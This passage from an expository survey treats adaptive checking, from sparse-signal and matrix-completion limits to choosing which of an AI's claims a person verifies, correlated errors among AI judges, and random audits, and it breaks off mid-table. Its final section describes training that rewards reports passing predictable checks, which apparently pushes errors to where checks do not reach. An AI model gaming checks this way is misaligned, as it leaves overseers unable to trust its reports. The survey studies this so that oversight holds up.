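Noise brings a different limit. Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, study a list of n numbers of which at most k are not zero. Each measurement returns a weighted sum of the entries plus an error with variance σ², and the squares of the weights add up to at most 1. With m measurements and random weights chosen in advance, standard methods reach an average squared error per entry of about

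(k / m) × log n × σ²

ignoring a constant. Most of the weight in this design falls on zeros. A checker could instead use half of the measurements to find the nonzero entries and the other half to measure them. If the search succeeds, the average squared error is

(2k / n) × (k / m) × σ²

For 10 nonzero entries out of 10,000, this is lower by a factor of about 4,600.

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee such a gain. For every adaptive strategy, there is a list with at most k nonzero entries (k being less than half of n) on which the average squared error is at least

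(1 / 33) × (k / m) × σ²

Apart from constants, adaptivity can therefore remove the logarithm and nothing else.

The reason is that the search uses up the budget. The squared weights of all m measurements add up to at most m, or m/n for the average entry. A nonzero entry of size μ therefore stands out from the noise by only about μ × √(m/n) / σ standard deviations. If each entry is nonzero with probability k/n, the expected number that the checker wrongly labels as zero or nonzero is at least

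k × (1 − (μ / 2σ) × √(m / n))

When μ is σ × √(n/m), this is half of k. The hardest lists have nonzero entries of roughly this size. Treating much smaller entries as zeros does little harm, and the checker can find much larger ones early.

In a simulation with 512 entries, one of them nonzero, and 128 measurements, the adaptive methods did about as well as the fixed design in the worst case. Once the nonzero entry passed a critical size, their error fell rapidly to nearly that of a checker that knew the entry's position beforehand.

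In a later paper, *Constrained adaptive sensing*, Davenport, Massimino and colleagues (2016) emphasise that adaptivity almost always helps in practice, because the hard cases occupy a narrow range of signal strengths. They put the possible gain at a factor of about (n/k) × log n when the nonzero entries are somewhat larger than in the worst case. But for the 512 entries and 128 measurements above, the guarantee they quote for one bisection method requires a nonzero entry about 12 times the noise level for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, compared with a critical size √(n/m) of only 2.

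The gain also depends on whether the checker can concentrate measurements on promising entries. An MRI scanner doesn't allow this, because it takes *Fourier measurements*, which give every entry a weight of the same magnitude. Davenport and colleagues prove that if the list itself is sparse, choosing adaptively among such measurements can't substantially improve the error, however strong the signal. The proof doesn't cover images that are sparse only after a change of coordinates. In their simulations of that case, a checker who knew where the nonzero components were could choose Fourier measurements that reduced the error by a factor of roughly n/k.

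Reading entries one at a time is closer to checking a table. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (Castro, 2014) lets the checker read any entry as precisely as desired, but limits the total precision to an average of one standard reading per entry. If the checker reads all n entries equally and few are nonzero, the size of the nonzero entries must grow in proportion to √(log n) for them to be detectable. An adaptive checker can take a rough look at every entry, drop those that seem empty and use the remaining precision on the others. The size needed then depends on the number of nonzero entries, not on the length of the list. With ten nonzero entries and a 5 per cent limit on the total error risk, Castro's lower bound on their size is 0.68 times the noise level for both a thousand and a million entries.

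### Why matrix completion escapes the theorem

Krishnamurthy and Singh proved that adaptive checkers can recover some tables from a small fraction of the entries that any passive plan would need. This doesn't contradict the classical theorem, which assumes a convex set, because low-rank tables don't form one. For example, a two-by-two table with a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere has rank one, and so does a table with its only 1 in the bottom-right corner. Their average has 0.5 in both corners and rank two.

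Suppose every column of a 100-by-100 table is a multiple of one column that contains no zeros. An adaptive checker needs at most 199 checks. As in the first section, it checks row 1, then a column where row 1 isn't zero. If row 1 contains only zeros, the whole table is zero. A fixed design has to include all 10,000 entries, because the table might have only one nonzero column, and an unchecked entry in that column could have any nonzero value.

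The proof of the classical theorem fails at the averaging step. On the table of zeros, the adaptive checker reads row 1 and stops, so the fixed design reads only row 1. Suppose two tables are zero outside column 40. In the first, column 40 contains only fives, and in the second it has a 5 in row 1 and sevens below. The two tables agree on row 1. Half of their difference has a 0 at the top of column 40 and −1 in the other 99 rows. The adaptive checker couldn't distinguish this table from the table of zeros, but it isn't a possible table, because its nonzero column contains a zero.

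By contrast, the tables whose nuclear norm is below a set limit form a convex symmetric set. The classical theorem therefore applies if a checker knows only that the nuclear norm is below this limit, and not that the rank is low. In that case, choosing checks adaptively but without randomness can reduce the worst-case error by at most a factor of two.

### A single nonzero entry

Choosing adaptively can gain nothing even when the table has low rank. In the first section's example, the table has a single nonzero entry, and any method may have to read every cell. Every answer is zero until the checker reads that entry, so an adaptive method works through a fixed list of cells, just as a fixed design does.

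If the entry is equally likely to be anywhere in a 1000-by-1000 table, m different checks find it with probability m / 1,000,000. A 50 per cent chance of finding it takes 500,000 checks, and a 90 per cent chance takes 900,000. Checking cells in a random order doesn't change these numbers. The adaptive checker makes fewer checks only because it can stop when it finds the entry, which happens after about 500,000 checks on average.

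The search takes far fewer checks if one check can return the sum of many cells. *Adaptivity provably helps* (Dutta and Grover, 2016) compares fixed and adaptive plans for finding one nonzero entry among N. Both need about log2 N sums, or 20 for about a million entries. The fixed plan can number the cells in binary and use one sum for each binary place, covering the cells with a 1 in that place. The adaptive plan can use bisection, which sums half of the cells, then half of the part that contains the entry, and so on.

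Adaptivity reduces the number of cells in the sums. With 20 sums over 1,048,576 cells, the fixed design includes about 10.5 million cells, counting repeats, and bisection includes about 1.05 million. Dutta and Grover prove that when the number of sums is on the order of log2 N, every fixed design includes on the order of N × log2 N cells. This matters if a larger sum takes more work, as it might in a laboratory that has to mix more samples.

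### Finding a boundary by bisection

Bisection also works with single checks if the entries are in a suitable order. Suppose 1,025 posts stand along a path, with class 0 up to some point and class 1 from there on. The checker knows the classes of the two end posts, so the change could be at any of the 1,024 links between neighbouring posts. Checking the middle post rules out half of the links, whichever class it has, and each later check can halve the remainder in the same way. Ten checks therefore find the change, since 2^10 is 1,024. This is the greedy splitting rule from the section on puzzles, in a case where an even split is always available.

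A fixed design must check all 1,023 posts between the ends to locate the change with certainty, because an unchecked post could lie on either side of the change. Ten evenly spaced checks would narrow the change to a stretch of about 93 links.

Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu (2015), in *S²*, extend bisection from paths to networks in which linked items usually belong to the same class. The name stands for "shortest shortest path". The algorithm works as follows:

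1. Check random items until two of them have different classes.
2. Among all pairs of checked items with different classes, find the pair joined by the shortest path, and check the item in the middle of that path.
3. Remove every link between two checked items with different classes, since each of these is a known part of the boundary.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no path joins items of different classes, then check another random item and continue until the budget runs out.

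Removing each link it finds across a boundary lets the algorithm follow the boundary instead of searching for each part separately. Suppose a grid has 1000 by 1000 items, with class 0 in the left half and class 1 in the right half. Random checks and about ten bisections find one link across the boundary. Once the algorithm removes that link, the shortest remaining path between the two items it joined goes through a neighbouring row and has only three links. Checking the two items in that row finds the next part of the boundary. The whole boundary takes about 2,000 checks, while a separate bisection in every row would take about 10,000. No method can be certain of the exact boundary with fewer than 2,000 checks, because it has to check every item that touches the boundary.

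How much choosing adaptively saves depends on the boundary between classes. If classes alternate along a path, every item touches a boundary, so the checker has to look at all the items. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found that adaptive choice doesn't help when an adversary sets the labels. Dasarathy and colleagues acknowledge this earlier finding and say their own results concern more realistic cases.

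The random checks can also miss a small region. If a class makes up 1 per cent of the items, the algorithm needs about 300 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. Before the first hit, it has no pair of different classes to bisect between. A single odd item among a million is as hard to find as the single nonzero entry in the table.

### Conditions under which adaptivity pays

- Some answers show where the remaining information is, as a nonzero value in row 1 shows which column to read.
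- The possible objects do not form a convex symmetric set, or the question is not linear, such as where a change occurs. Otherwise the checker needs random choices to gain more than a factor of two in the worst case.
- The first clue is likely to appear while most of the budget is left. The important part has to be large enough to hit and strong enough to stand out from the noise.
- The checker can aim later checks at what the earlier ones found.

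## Which of an AI's claims should a person check first?

An AI system's answer to a long question contains many claims, and a reader rarely has time to verify all of them. Some claims depend on others. For example, a report on a town might state its population and then give six amounts of spending per person calculated from it. Verifying the population gives the reader evidence about all seven claims.

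In the comparison with tables and maps, each claim is an entry, and a claim that a person has verified is an anchor. The links between claims, such as a calculation, an inference or a shared source, play the role that low rank plays in matrix completion and the rules play in Sudoku.

The theorems do not carry over to an AI's claims. Krishnamurthy and Singh's guarantee for the column-by-column test needs a table of exactly low rank, and Ma and colleagues' guarantee for greedy plans needs values that follow bell curves with known correlations. An AI's answer isn't guaranteed to meet either condition. For AI oversight, "check the entries that determine the most others" is therefore a suggestion that needs support from probability calculations and experiments. It also requires that the checker know which claims are linked, and that an error in one claim make the linked claims wrong too. A low-rank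 table meets both requirements automatically.

### Influence can outweigh doubt

Suppose the population in the town report has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong population makes all six amounts per person wrong too. The report also makes three separate claims, such as the year the town hall opened, each with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Checking one of these three, the most doubtful claims in the report, exposes 0.2 false claims on average, while checking the population exposes 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, because an error there makes seven claims false.

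The table gives the average number of false claims left in the report after the reader corrects every error a check reveals and recalculates the amounts.

| Checks made | Most doubtful first | Most influential first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

As with the twelve film customers, the order of checking matters only when the budget is too small to cover every independent source of error. The rule is also the same, which is to choose the check expected to reduce total error the most, but here it applies to true and false claims instead of ratings. The population remains the best first check unless its chance of being wrong is below about 3 per cent (0.2 / 7 ≈ 0.029).

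Errors in the arithmetic give a reader who checks the most doubtful claims first even less reason to start with the population. If the AI system also gets each of the six calculations wrong 5 per cent of the time, each amount per person has a 14.5 per cent chance of being false (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05). The amounts are then more doubtful than the population figure, so this reader would check the population last. Checking an amount is a poor substitute for checking the population, because if the amount is false, there is a 69 per cent chance that the population is wrong and a 31 per cent chance that only the calculation is.

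In this example the reader could write down the whole plan in advance, because the answers affect the other probabilities only through the population. Feedback becomes useful when claims share a hidden cause. Suppose the three separate claims come from one website, which has a 25 per cent chance of being careless. If it is careless, each of its claims is wrong 65 per cent of the time. Otherwise each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Before any checks, each claim still has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the first one the reader checks is false, the chance for each of the others rises to 54 per cent. If it is true, the chance falls to 12 per cent.

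Checks also take different amounts of time, so a reader should compare claims by how many errors checking them would expose per minute. *Scrutinizer* (2020) describes a system for human fact-checkers that plans the order of the claims and the questions to ask about each. The system is designed to translate a claim into a database query. When its confidence in the translation is high, the fact-checker only has to confirm the query, which is usually faster than checking the claim from scratch.

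### Where do the links come from?

The formulas in a spreadsheet or program show which values depend on which, but in ordinary prose somebody has to work out which claims depend on which. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to do this. GPT-4o receives a list of claims and fills in a table, with a 1 wherever one claim relies on another and a 0 everywhere else. It is instructed to include reliance that the claims do not state openly.

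These links are also AI output and can be wrong. If the model missed five of the six links in the town report, the population would seem to affect only two claims, and its score would drop to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, no higher than that of a doubtful separate claim. An invented link instead leads the reader to treat an unsupported claim as settled.

Another approach is to estimate the links by experiment. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions that a reasoning model wrote to 10 hard mathematics problems, one right and one wrong for each problem, with an average length of 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers restarted the model 100 times from the point just before it and kept the restarts in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. They then compared the final answers from those restarts with the answers the model gave when it kept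 the original sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations.

The influential sentences that Bogdan and colleagues call "thought anchors" steer the model's answer whether or not they are true, so they are not anchors in the sense of verified values. A sentence that states a plan can't really be true or false. Estimating influence this way also takes a lot of compute, since 100 restarts for each of 144 sentences comes to 14,400 restarts for one solution.

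The estimated links depend on the method, too. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much each later sentence changed. The correlation between these links and the ones from restarting was 0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, because the methods capture partly different effects and the restarts are noisy. But with a correlation this low, the two methods would often point a person to different sentences to check.

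### Do errors spread along the links?

A wrong population makes every amount per person wrong, but it doesn't affect the claim that the town spends more per person on schools than on roads, because both amounts are divided by the same number. More generally, a conclusion drawn from a false premise is unsupported but may still be true.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error-finder on 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions of all the papers held after revision.

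A checker can allow for this by counting only the linked claims that would probably fail. In the town report, the population figure should still be checked before a doubtful separate claim if an error in the population would falsify more than one in six of the claims that rely on it. This condition is easier to meet when those claims follow by exact calculation than when they rest on loose arguments.

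Links can also work in only one direction. *KGEval* (Ojha and Talukdar, 2016) gives an example from ice hockey. If a person confirms that the Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, it follows that the arena is a stadium and the Red Wings are a sports team, but confirming that the Red Wings are a sports team does not show where they play. In a low-rank table, by contrast, a known entry can help to determine its neighbours in every direction.

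### Experiments that use the links

Ojha and Talukdar used such rules in KGEval, a system that estimates what share of the facts in a *knowledge graph* is correct. Knowledge graphs are large collections of facts that software extracts from web pages. KGEval repeatedly picks the fact whose verification would settle the most other facts, asks a person whether it is correct, and applies the rules to the answer. It stops when its estimate of the overall accuracy stops changing.

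On 1,860 facts about sport, of which 91 per cent were correct, KGEval needed 140 human checks, and its estimate of the share correct was off by 0.5 percentage points. Checking random facts without using the rules took 623 checks, and the estimate was off by 1.3 points. On 1,386 facts from a second collection, KGEval needed 204 checks and random checking needed 513.

Most of this saving seems to come from the rules rather than the choice of facts. When the researchers checked random facts but applied the rules to the answers, the estimate was about as accurate and took "1.2x more" checks, which probably means about 170 instead of 140. KGEval needed 259 checks without the longest rules, which combine three facts to reach a conclusion, and 335 when the rules that combine two facts were also removed.

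KGEval treats its rules as true, although software learned most of them from the same collections of facts. It also estimates overall accuracy, which is easier than finding each false claim. The researchers prove that its greedy choice settles at least 63 per cent as many facts as the best possible choice, but they don't prove that the rules settle those facts correctly.

*User Guidance for Efficient Fact Checking* (Nguyen, Weidlich and colleagues, 2019) compared influence with doubt more directly. Its largest dataset contained 4,856 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, 80,421 documents that mentioned them, and the 23,260 sources of those documents. A claim is more believable if trustworthy sources support it, and a source is more trustworthy if its claims hold up, so a verdict on one claim changes the estimated probability that other claims from the same sources are true.

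The researchers tried five ways of choosing the next claim:

- at random
- by doubt, taking the claim with the most evenly balanced probability
- by influence, taking the claim whose verdict should most reduce the uncertainty about all the claims
- by what the verdict would show about the sources
- by a hybrid of the last two

The hybrid method needed verdicts on 31 per cent of the claims (about 1,500) to label 90 per cent of them correctly. Every other method needed verdicts on at least 67 per cent (about 3,250). If every verdict was right, the hybrid method's model was correct on about 86 per cent of the unchecked claims, compared with at most 70 per cent for the other methods' models.

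Choosing claims by doubt alone or by influence alone did badly in this test. To exploit shared sources, a checker apparently has to learn which sources are bad as well as which claims are uncertain. A simulated user returned the dataset's own verdicts in these comparisons, so the results measure how many claims were checked, not how long people would take.

Nguyen and colleagues also let the simulated user make mistakes. Because the claims are linked, a mistaken verdict tends to clash with the others, and the system prompts the user to reconsider it. The system caught all the mistakes on each of three datasets when 15 per cent of verdicts were wrong, and 79 per cent of them on Snopes when 30 per cent were wrong.

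### Sharing expert time among separate answers

People often need to check whole, unrelated solutions, such as a hundred attempted proofs of different theorems. Influence no longer matters because no solution supports another, so the problem is to direct the expert to the ones worth checking.

Nie and colleagues consider a situation in which valid solutions are rare and losing one is costly. Their automatic filter, OSVerify, may reject at most a small share of the valid solutions, such as 5 per cent, and should reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit. An expert then reviews whatever is left. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, the average number of reviews for each valid solution that gets through is

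1 + (1 − p) × (share of invalid solutions kept) / (p × share of valid solutions kept)

OSVerify separates looking for errors from judging them. One model reads the whole solution, then each half and each quarter, and lists possible errors. Another model judges each listed error 16 times, and the filter rejects the solution if enough judgements agree that some error is real and serious. The method assumes that judging a specific accusation is easier than finding a fault in a long argument. On a set of research-level problems, the same model separated good from bad much better when it judged single errors (0.90) than when it judged whole solutions (0.68), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

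The researchers compared OSVerify with asking a model for 16 verdicts on each solution and counting votes. At the 5 per cent limit, on Putnam competition problems, voting filtered out 38.4 per cent of the invalid solutions and OSVerify 70.4 per cent. Training the judging model raised OSVerify's figure to 89.6 per cent. If one solution in 20 were valid, an expert would review about 13 solutions for each valid one with voting, 7 with OSVerify and 3 with the trained version. Across three sets of problems, OSVerify left experts an average of 46 per cent fewer invalid solutions than voting did, and 57 per cent fewer after training.

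The researchers calculated these savings from solutions with known labels and did not measure experts' working time. They also chose each filter's threshold using the same solutions on which they evaluated it, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. When required to keep every valid solution, the untrained filter rejected nothing on the Putnam problems.

How much could any such filter help? You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit for a checker who screens K records cheaply and verifies B of them carefully. Suppose a share p of the records is worth verifying, and J is the information, in bits, that the cheap screening gives about whether a record is one of them. The share of careful checks that land on such a record is at most about

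p + 0.59 × √(J × K / B)

With 10,000 records, 100 careful checks and p of 1 per cent, random checking finds one worthwhile record on average. If screening gives only 0.001 bits per record, about an eightieth of what perfect screening would give, the limit is close to 20. Weak screening can therefore greatly increase the number of worthwhile records found with the same number of careful checks. But the screening's contribution grows with the square root of the number of records screened, so doubling it takes four times as many records.

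The benefit is sometimes far below the limit. When there are many more records than careful checks, the benefit depends on how often the screening gives an extremely high score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of records screened. You's work shows that the limit is attainable only for weak screening and independent claims. The analysis also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screening, an assumption the next section drops.

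Sometimes a person wants to estimate a rate rather than check particular claims, for instance to find out whether more than a certain share of a system's responses break a safety policy. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, describe SCALE, a method that chooses how to check each response: with an AI judge, with a human, or with an AI judge followed by a human if the AI's report leaves enough doubt. SCALE keeps a running tally of the evidence for two possible rates and stops when the evidence clearly favors one.

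For one benchmark case, Ham and colleagues calculated that SCALE cost up to 36 per cent less than using only the AI or only people, whichever was cheaper, depending on the cost of a human check. The saving reached 39 per cent when they required more reliable conclusions. It was largest when human checks were moderately expensive. SCALE relied almost entirely on people when human checks were cheap, and almost entirely on the AI when they were very expensive. A human check after an AI report is useful only for resolving the uncertainty that the report leaves, so there is little point in having people confirm reports that are nearly always right. Applying this rule requires knowing how often each kind of report is right, which Ham and colleagues estimate from a pilot sample that both the AI and people judge.

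### When checking makes the answers worse

A check can only serve as an anchor if it is reliable. Suppose the person checking the town report is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the report follows their verdict. Checking the population then corrects 0.1 × 0.95 × 7 = 0.67 claims on average but spoils 0.9 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.32, for a net gain of 0.35. The net gain from checking a separate claim is 0.15. A wrong verdict on the population can spoil seven claims, and the gain from checking it falls from 3.5 times that of a separate claim, with a perfect checker, to 2.3 times.

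If the checker is wrong 10 per cent of the time, checking the population gains nothing, while checking a doubtful separate claim still helps. In general, following the checker's verdict does more good than harm only if the checker is wrong less often than the claim is. A fallible checker should therefore either skip claims that are probably right, even when a lot depends on them, or check them more than once.

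Experiments in which a model checks its own work show the same pattern. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had a small language model solve problems, then construct at least two tests of each answer and change the answer only if the tests failed. On 500 competition mathematics problems, 59.0 per cent of its first answers were right. Checking every answer raised this to 75.5 per cent, and checking only the 48 per cent that a separate predictor marked as repairable raised it to 76.3 per cent.

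The difference between those two results is small enough to be chance. A clearer benefit of selective checking was that it changed right answers into wrong ones less often, on 1.0 per cent of the problems compared with 2.2 per cent when the model checked everything.

Checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 72.3 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The checks corrected about 1.8 per cent of the answers but changed 5.9 per cent from right to wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, checking everything left accuracy at 93.4 per cent, while checking only 3 per cent of the answers raised it to 94.5.

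The signals that identified the answers worth checking were mostly simple ones, such as whether the model had finished its attempt. Of the 1,319 school problems, 38 had attempts that ran out of space before the model finished. Checking raised accuracy on these from 16 to 53 per cent, but lowered it from 95.7 to 94.6 per cent on the finished attempts. A simple predictor that used such signals did almost as well as a trained language model.

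Dip and colleagues also found that giving the model more space for its first attempt worked as well as selective checking on both sets of mathematics problems and used less computation. In some cases, then, it is better to use computation to produce the answer than to check it.

### Checks that teach an automatic checker

A person's verdicts can also help train an automatic checker, and this changes which claims are best to check first. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a well-known early example by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, people labelled the individual steps of solutions to mathematics problems, and the labels trained a model to score steps. The researchers preferred to send people solutions that the current model scored highly but whose final answers were wrong. Each of these was sure to contain a mistake the model had missed, whereas labels on an obviously bad solution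 would have improved it little.

This is a form of adaptive sampling, because the model's latest errors determine what gets labeled next. It requires knowing the right final answers, which are available for exercises but not for open questions.

Later work used step scores to guide a model's search for a solution, and some newer methods vary how much checking each intermediate step receives. Labeling also relies less on people now. To train the judging model in OSVerify, Nie and colleagues gave a language model the reference answer and asked it five times whether a proposed error in a wrong solution was serious. They kept the error as a positive example if the model judged it serious at least three times.

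### How directly has anyone tested the comparison?

Experiments in which people check a language model's linked claims in an order based on the links are hard to find. The knowledge-graph and Snopes experiments have linked claims and carefully chosen checks, but older software extracted the facts and a simulation replaced the Snopes fact-checker. The experiments on AI solutions involve language models and limited access to experts, but the solutions are not linked.

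The closest match to matrix completion is the evaluation of AI models, where the data is a table of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23 per cent of the table. The table had a rank of about two, so two numbers per model largely determine all its scores.

They then picked five benchmarks one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved predictions of the other scores. They used the same five for every model. Half of all predictions were within 3.9 points of the real score, and benchmarks picked at random did clearly worse. But the researchers chose and tested the five on the same table and counted the known scores as predictions with no error, so the error would be larger for a new model. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from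 earlier models' data and five randomly chosen scores per new model. The typical error was 4.8 points, again counting the known scores as exact.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, describes an adaptive method called active matrix completion. The evaluator predicts a model's answers to the untested questions, then asks the question that should improve those predictions most. *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering* (2025) compares this kind of testing to recommending films to a new customer, who first rates some popular films and then gets suggestions based on people with similar tastes.

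The survey also lists drawbacks that would apply to checking claims. Waiting for each answer takes time, and the questions an adaptive method selects don't represent the whole test, so an average over them is misleading without a correction.

Random selection makes that correction simple. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of a new model's scores to predict the rest of its scores in a table of models and test questions, then uses the same sample to correct the predictions. Suppose the predicted scores average 0.80 over all the questions, but on the randomly checked ones the predictions average 0.76 and the real scores average 0.70. The predictions are 0.06 too high on the checked questions, so the corrected estimate of the model's average score is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74.

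The correction works even if the table doesn't have low rank, though the predictions then stop helping. The margins of error were up to 30 per cent narrower than with the checked scores alone, an improvement that would otherwise take about twice as many checks. But Fisch and colleagues estimate only a model's average score.

Work on consistency starts with no checks at all. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model repeatedly labels a set of examples, removes contradictions between the labels, trains on part of the set and relabels the rest. The resulting labels fit together and predict each other well, but they can still be wrong, just as a Sudoku grid filled in without clues can follow every rule and not match the intended solution. Only the model's original training makes the true labels more likely than other consistent sets.

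A few verified labels would act like the clues in a puzzle. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses verified labels combined with a preference for consistent answers. It proves that this preference, with consistency judged by the pretrained model, maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The theory takes the number of verified labels as given, so the result doesn't show which examples a person should verify.

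*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) proposes that automatic solvers test a whole network of arguments for consistency while people verify a small sample for correctness. The proposal has not yet been tested end to end, and it leaves open how to choose the sample.

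## What if the AI is confidently wrong or can foresee the checks?

Every rule for choosing checks in the previous section relies on a signal, such as a model's doubt about a claim or a map of the claims that depend on it. A false claim that triggers no signal looks the same as a settled one, so a checker who follows the signal never reaches it. The unusual column in the table of fives was hidden in the same way. Unlike the table, an AI system can change in response to the checker's plan. If training rewards reports that pass a predictable check, it favours errors in places the check doesn't cover, even if the system isn't trying to deceive people.

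### Errors that look like settled claims

A simple way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often it gives the same answer. Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students had collected this way from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. On a set of hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. These high-agreement cases included about 70 per cent of all the questions it got wrong. A checker who looked only at questions with scattered answers would have missed most of the errors.

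*HACK* (2025) identifies errors that models make with high certainty even though they have the correct knowledge.

A second model catches fewer errors than an independent judge would, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known right choices. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time would both be wrong on 0.6 per cent of the pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5 per cent, so each judge misses about 60 per cent of the other's errors.

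If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. The correlation among the three leading models was 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 judges. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5. The leading models and the smaller ones shared few errors with each other, but the smaller ones made many more errors of their own. A vote among 11 judges of both kinds was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone.

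*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the same effect on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, even though on 98.4 per cent of them at least one model was right. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term *shared-error floor* for the chance that all the models agree on the same wrong answer. No rule based on agreement can detect these errors, just as a double check can't reveal a mistake both answers share.

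### Correct answers for the wrong questions

Confident errors also do damage when a model learns from its own answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding attempts that reach a known correct answer. If nobody has the correct answers, researchers can instead reward attempts that match the model's most common answer. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) found that models trained this way on mathematics problems improved at first and then collapsed, while their most common answers became less and less accurate. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed problems whose most common answer was wrong.

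They then gave the model correct answers to 20 per cent of the problems and tried several ways of choosing which ones. On most of the other problems, the model still learned from its own most common answers. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 models of three sizes, in billions of parameters.

| Problems with correct answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
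| 20%, at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, by how scattered the model's answers were | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, by the model's probability for its responses | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20%, by the true effect of a correction | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, by CARE, the researchers' method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing problems by the model's uncertainty did no better than choosing at random, and neither did much better than using no correct answers at all.

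Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and seven of them give the same answer. Supplying the correct answer changes none of the rewards if the seven are right, but reverses every reward if the seven are wrong and the eighth is right. The answers are equally concentrated in both cases, so a rule that selects problems with scattered answers would skip both. Wang and colleagues measure the effect of a correction by the distance between the rewards before and after it, with each set rescaled to the same mean and spread. This distance is 0 in the first case and 5.7 in the second, the largest value possible with eight attempts.

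CARE predicts the distance because calculating it requires the correct answer. One small classifier estimates whether the most common answer is right. If it probably isn't, another estimates the effect of a correction. Both keep learning from the correct answers CARE acquires. CARE spends the budget on the problems with the largest predicted effects, trains on the most common answer where it looks reliable, and discards everything else.

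CARE did better than choosing by the true effect, which shows that part of its advantage comes from discarding unreliable answers. The choice of problems also mattered, since performance fell when the researchers replaced the second classifier with a random choice among the doubtful problems.

### How much does a clean random audit show?

Random checks don't depend on a signal, but they provide less assurance as a report gets longer. If a report has n claims, of which f are false, and the checker picks b claims at random, the chance of missing every false one is

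(ways to choose b claims from the n − f true ones) / (ways to choose b claims from all n)

For two false claims, this simplifies to (n − b) × (n − b − 1) / (n × (n − 1)).

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use this formula to calculate how far to trust a report after an audit finds nothing wrong. Suppose half of all reports contain two false claims and the other half contain none. If a report with false claims passes the audit with probability q, the probability that a passing report has no false claims is 1 / (1 + q). For a reader to be at least 80 per cent sure that a passing report has no false claims, q must be at most 0.25.

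For a report with 10 claims, five checks are enough, because q is 5 × 4 / (10 × 9) = 0.22 and the probability is 82 per cent. For a report with 80 claims, the reader needs 40 checks, so q is 40 × 39 / (80 × 79) = 0.247 and the probability is just over 80 per cent. With 39 checks, q is 0.26, which is slightly too high. When only a few claims are false, assurance depends mainly on the share of claims checked, so the number of checks has to grow in proportion to the length of the report.

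A bad report can therefore pass more easily if it contains more true claims. With five checks, a report with two false claims passes 22 per cent of the time if it has 10 claims and 88 per cent of the time if it has 80. A clean audit of the longer report raises the reader's confidence only from 50 to 53 per cent. If a fifth of a bad report's claims are false at every length, five checks work almost as well on long reports as on short ones. The reader's confidence after a clean audit is then 82 per cent for a report with 10 claims and 76 per cent for one with 80.

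Bańka and Chudziak got nearly the same figures by simulating audits of reports assembled from labelled claims. The simulated checks were always right and the false claims were placed independently, so the simulations confirm the arithmetic but don't show how real AI reports behave.

### One false claim among a hundred

Suppose a report makes 100 claims, one of which is false, and the checker can verify 10. A signal ranks the claims by how doubtful they look. When the signal works, the false claim is equally likely to be any of the 10 most doubtful, and when it fails, the false claim is among the other 90. The table gives the chance of finding the false claim.

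| Policy | Signal works | Signal is blind |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 most doubtful claims | 100% | 0% |
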